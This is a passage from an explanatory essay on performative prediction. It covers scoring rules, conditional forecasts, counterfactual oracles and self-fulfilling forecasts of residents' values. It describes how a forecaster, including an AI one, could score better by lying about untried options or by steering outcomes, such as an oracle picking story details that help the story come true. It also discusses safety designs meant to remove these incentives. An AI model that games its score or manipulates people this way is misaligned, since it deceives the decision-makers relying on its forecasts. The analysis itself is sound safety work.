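One remedy is to change the scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit, some rule makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as we like. But every such rule has very uneven stakes, which they compare to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. An AI trained this way might forecast badly where the stakes were low. They also prove that no rule can give the same guarantee for three or more outcomes, such as whether few, some or most households leave the shore. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simpler rules that discourage manipulation, but in a model that includes audits.

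Training the system to treat outcomes as fixed avoids these uneven stakes, but the outcome may then depend on where the system's forecast happens to start. In the bank example, a system that starts at 50% ends up forecasting a 10% chance of a run, while one that starts at 70% ends up at 90%. Nobody has deliberately steered the bank toward either outcome or considered which would be better.

Another remedy is to publish a forecast for each possible action. This works well for the school that might get emergency funding, because "20% with the money, 80% without it" stays true whatever the province does. Parents may still react to the two numbers, and the forecaster still has to separate what an action causes from what merely accompanies it.

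Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to cheat. Suppose Delta's retreat has a 60% chance of meeting its targets, raising houses has a 5% chance, and the council will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the council chooses retreat and her expected Brier score is 0.24. If she instead claims that retreat has no chance, the council raises the houses, which almost certainly fails, and her expected score improves to about 0.05. Nobody can score her lie about retreat, because the council never tried it. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with identifying this incentive in 2010. Making some decisions at random, as in Hanson's lottery, would help, but it has the same drawbacks here.

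The most radical remedy is to have an AI predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a system a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, a separate mechanism occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Developers can then reward the oracle for accuracy only in those cases. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it has nothing to gain by influencing them.

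For the school, the oracle would answer 80%, the chance of closure if the province doesn't see a warning. The province would read this and send the money, which would reduce the chance to 20%. The published forecast would then be wrong about the future, but it would have worked as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about risks in general, that we want predictions of disaster to keep the disaster from happening.

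This remedy has several costs:

- Parents still don't know what will happen now that everyone has read the answer.
- If the mechanism hides 1% of answers, developers need about 100 questions to get one they can score. This is feasible for school closures but not for the relocation of a town.
- Each time the mechanism hides a warning, the province can't act on it, and a school that could have been saved may close.
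- If neighbouring towns publish forecasts from similar systems, hiding the answer in Delta doesn't produce a world without forecasts.

A related proposal doesn't require hiding answers. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers estimating what would happen if a prediction system weren't in use, partly from data collected while it is in use. In the setting the paper studies, such a forecast doesn't get the best score, but retraining doesn't change it.

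Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information the oracle can transmit, for example by making it choose from a short list of answers. An oracle that previews the future through a story, such as a 1,000-word letter from 2060, can choose details that help the story come true. Limiting it to "open" or "closed" gives it much less scope to do this, but also removes nearly everything that makes such a letter worth reading.

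### Predicting that people will come to accept something

Forecasts of values may be especially prone to fulfilling themselves, since people often look to others when deciding what is acceptable. Suppose Delta's council forecasts what share of residents will accept compulsory buyouts by 2040. Of the residents, 40% will make up their own minds, and half of these will accept the buyouts. The other 60% will follow the forecast, so if the council publishes 80%, then 80% of them will accept. The total share who accept is:

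0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × p = 0.2 + 0.6p

The formula is the same as for the school. If the council publishes 80%, a later survey will find 68%, and the forecast will look too high.

Now suppose that 90% of residents follow the forecast. If the council publishes 80%, the survey will find 77%, which most people would consider a success, yet only half of those who decided for themselves accept the buyouts. If everybody followed the forecast, any forecast would be exactly right, whether it was 10% or 90%. So the more residents follow the forecast, the less we can learn from its accuracy about what they would think without it.

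Real people don't all react to a forecast in the same direction. Election researchers describe a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the party that polls show ahead, and an underdog effect, in which they move towards the one behind. Likewise, a resident who hates compulsory buyouts might start organising against them after hearing that most people will accept them.

The evidence that forecasts of values change values is only indirect. Merton's example of the unionists shows that a shared belief about people can change how those people behave. Imagining a candidate winning changed what Carroll's students expected, but the experiment doesn't show that it changed whom they wanted to win. No one has yet explained why ChatGPT users' ideas lost variety faster after model updates. None of these studies showed people a forecast of moral change and then measured those people's moral views.

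Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run without deceiving anyone. Different honest methods already produce different forecasts of the same opinion, as GPT-4o and a straight-line projection did for the General Social Survey. Researchers could show one forecast to some people, a higher one to others and only today's figures to the rest, and explain how they made each forecast. They would then ask everyone for their own opinion, immediately and again a few months later. If people who saw the higher forecast were still more accepting months later, the forecast would have changed their own opinions and not only what they expected of others.

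If a council had several forecasts of its residents' values, each of which would come true if published, it couldn't use accuracy to choose between them. It could publish all of them, along with its best estimate of how much publishing them would change the outcome. But if it published only the one it preferred, it would be campaigning for that future, and residents could fairly ask it to defend that future on its merits.
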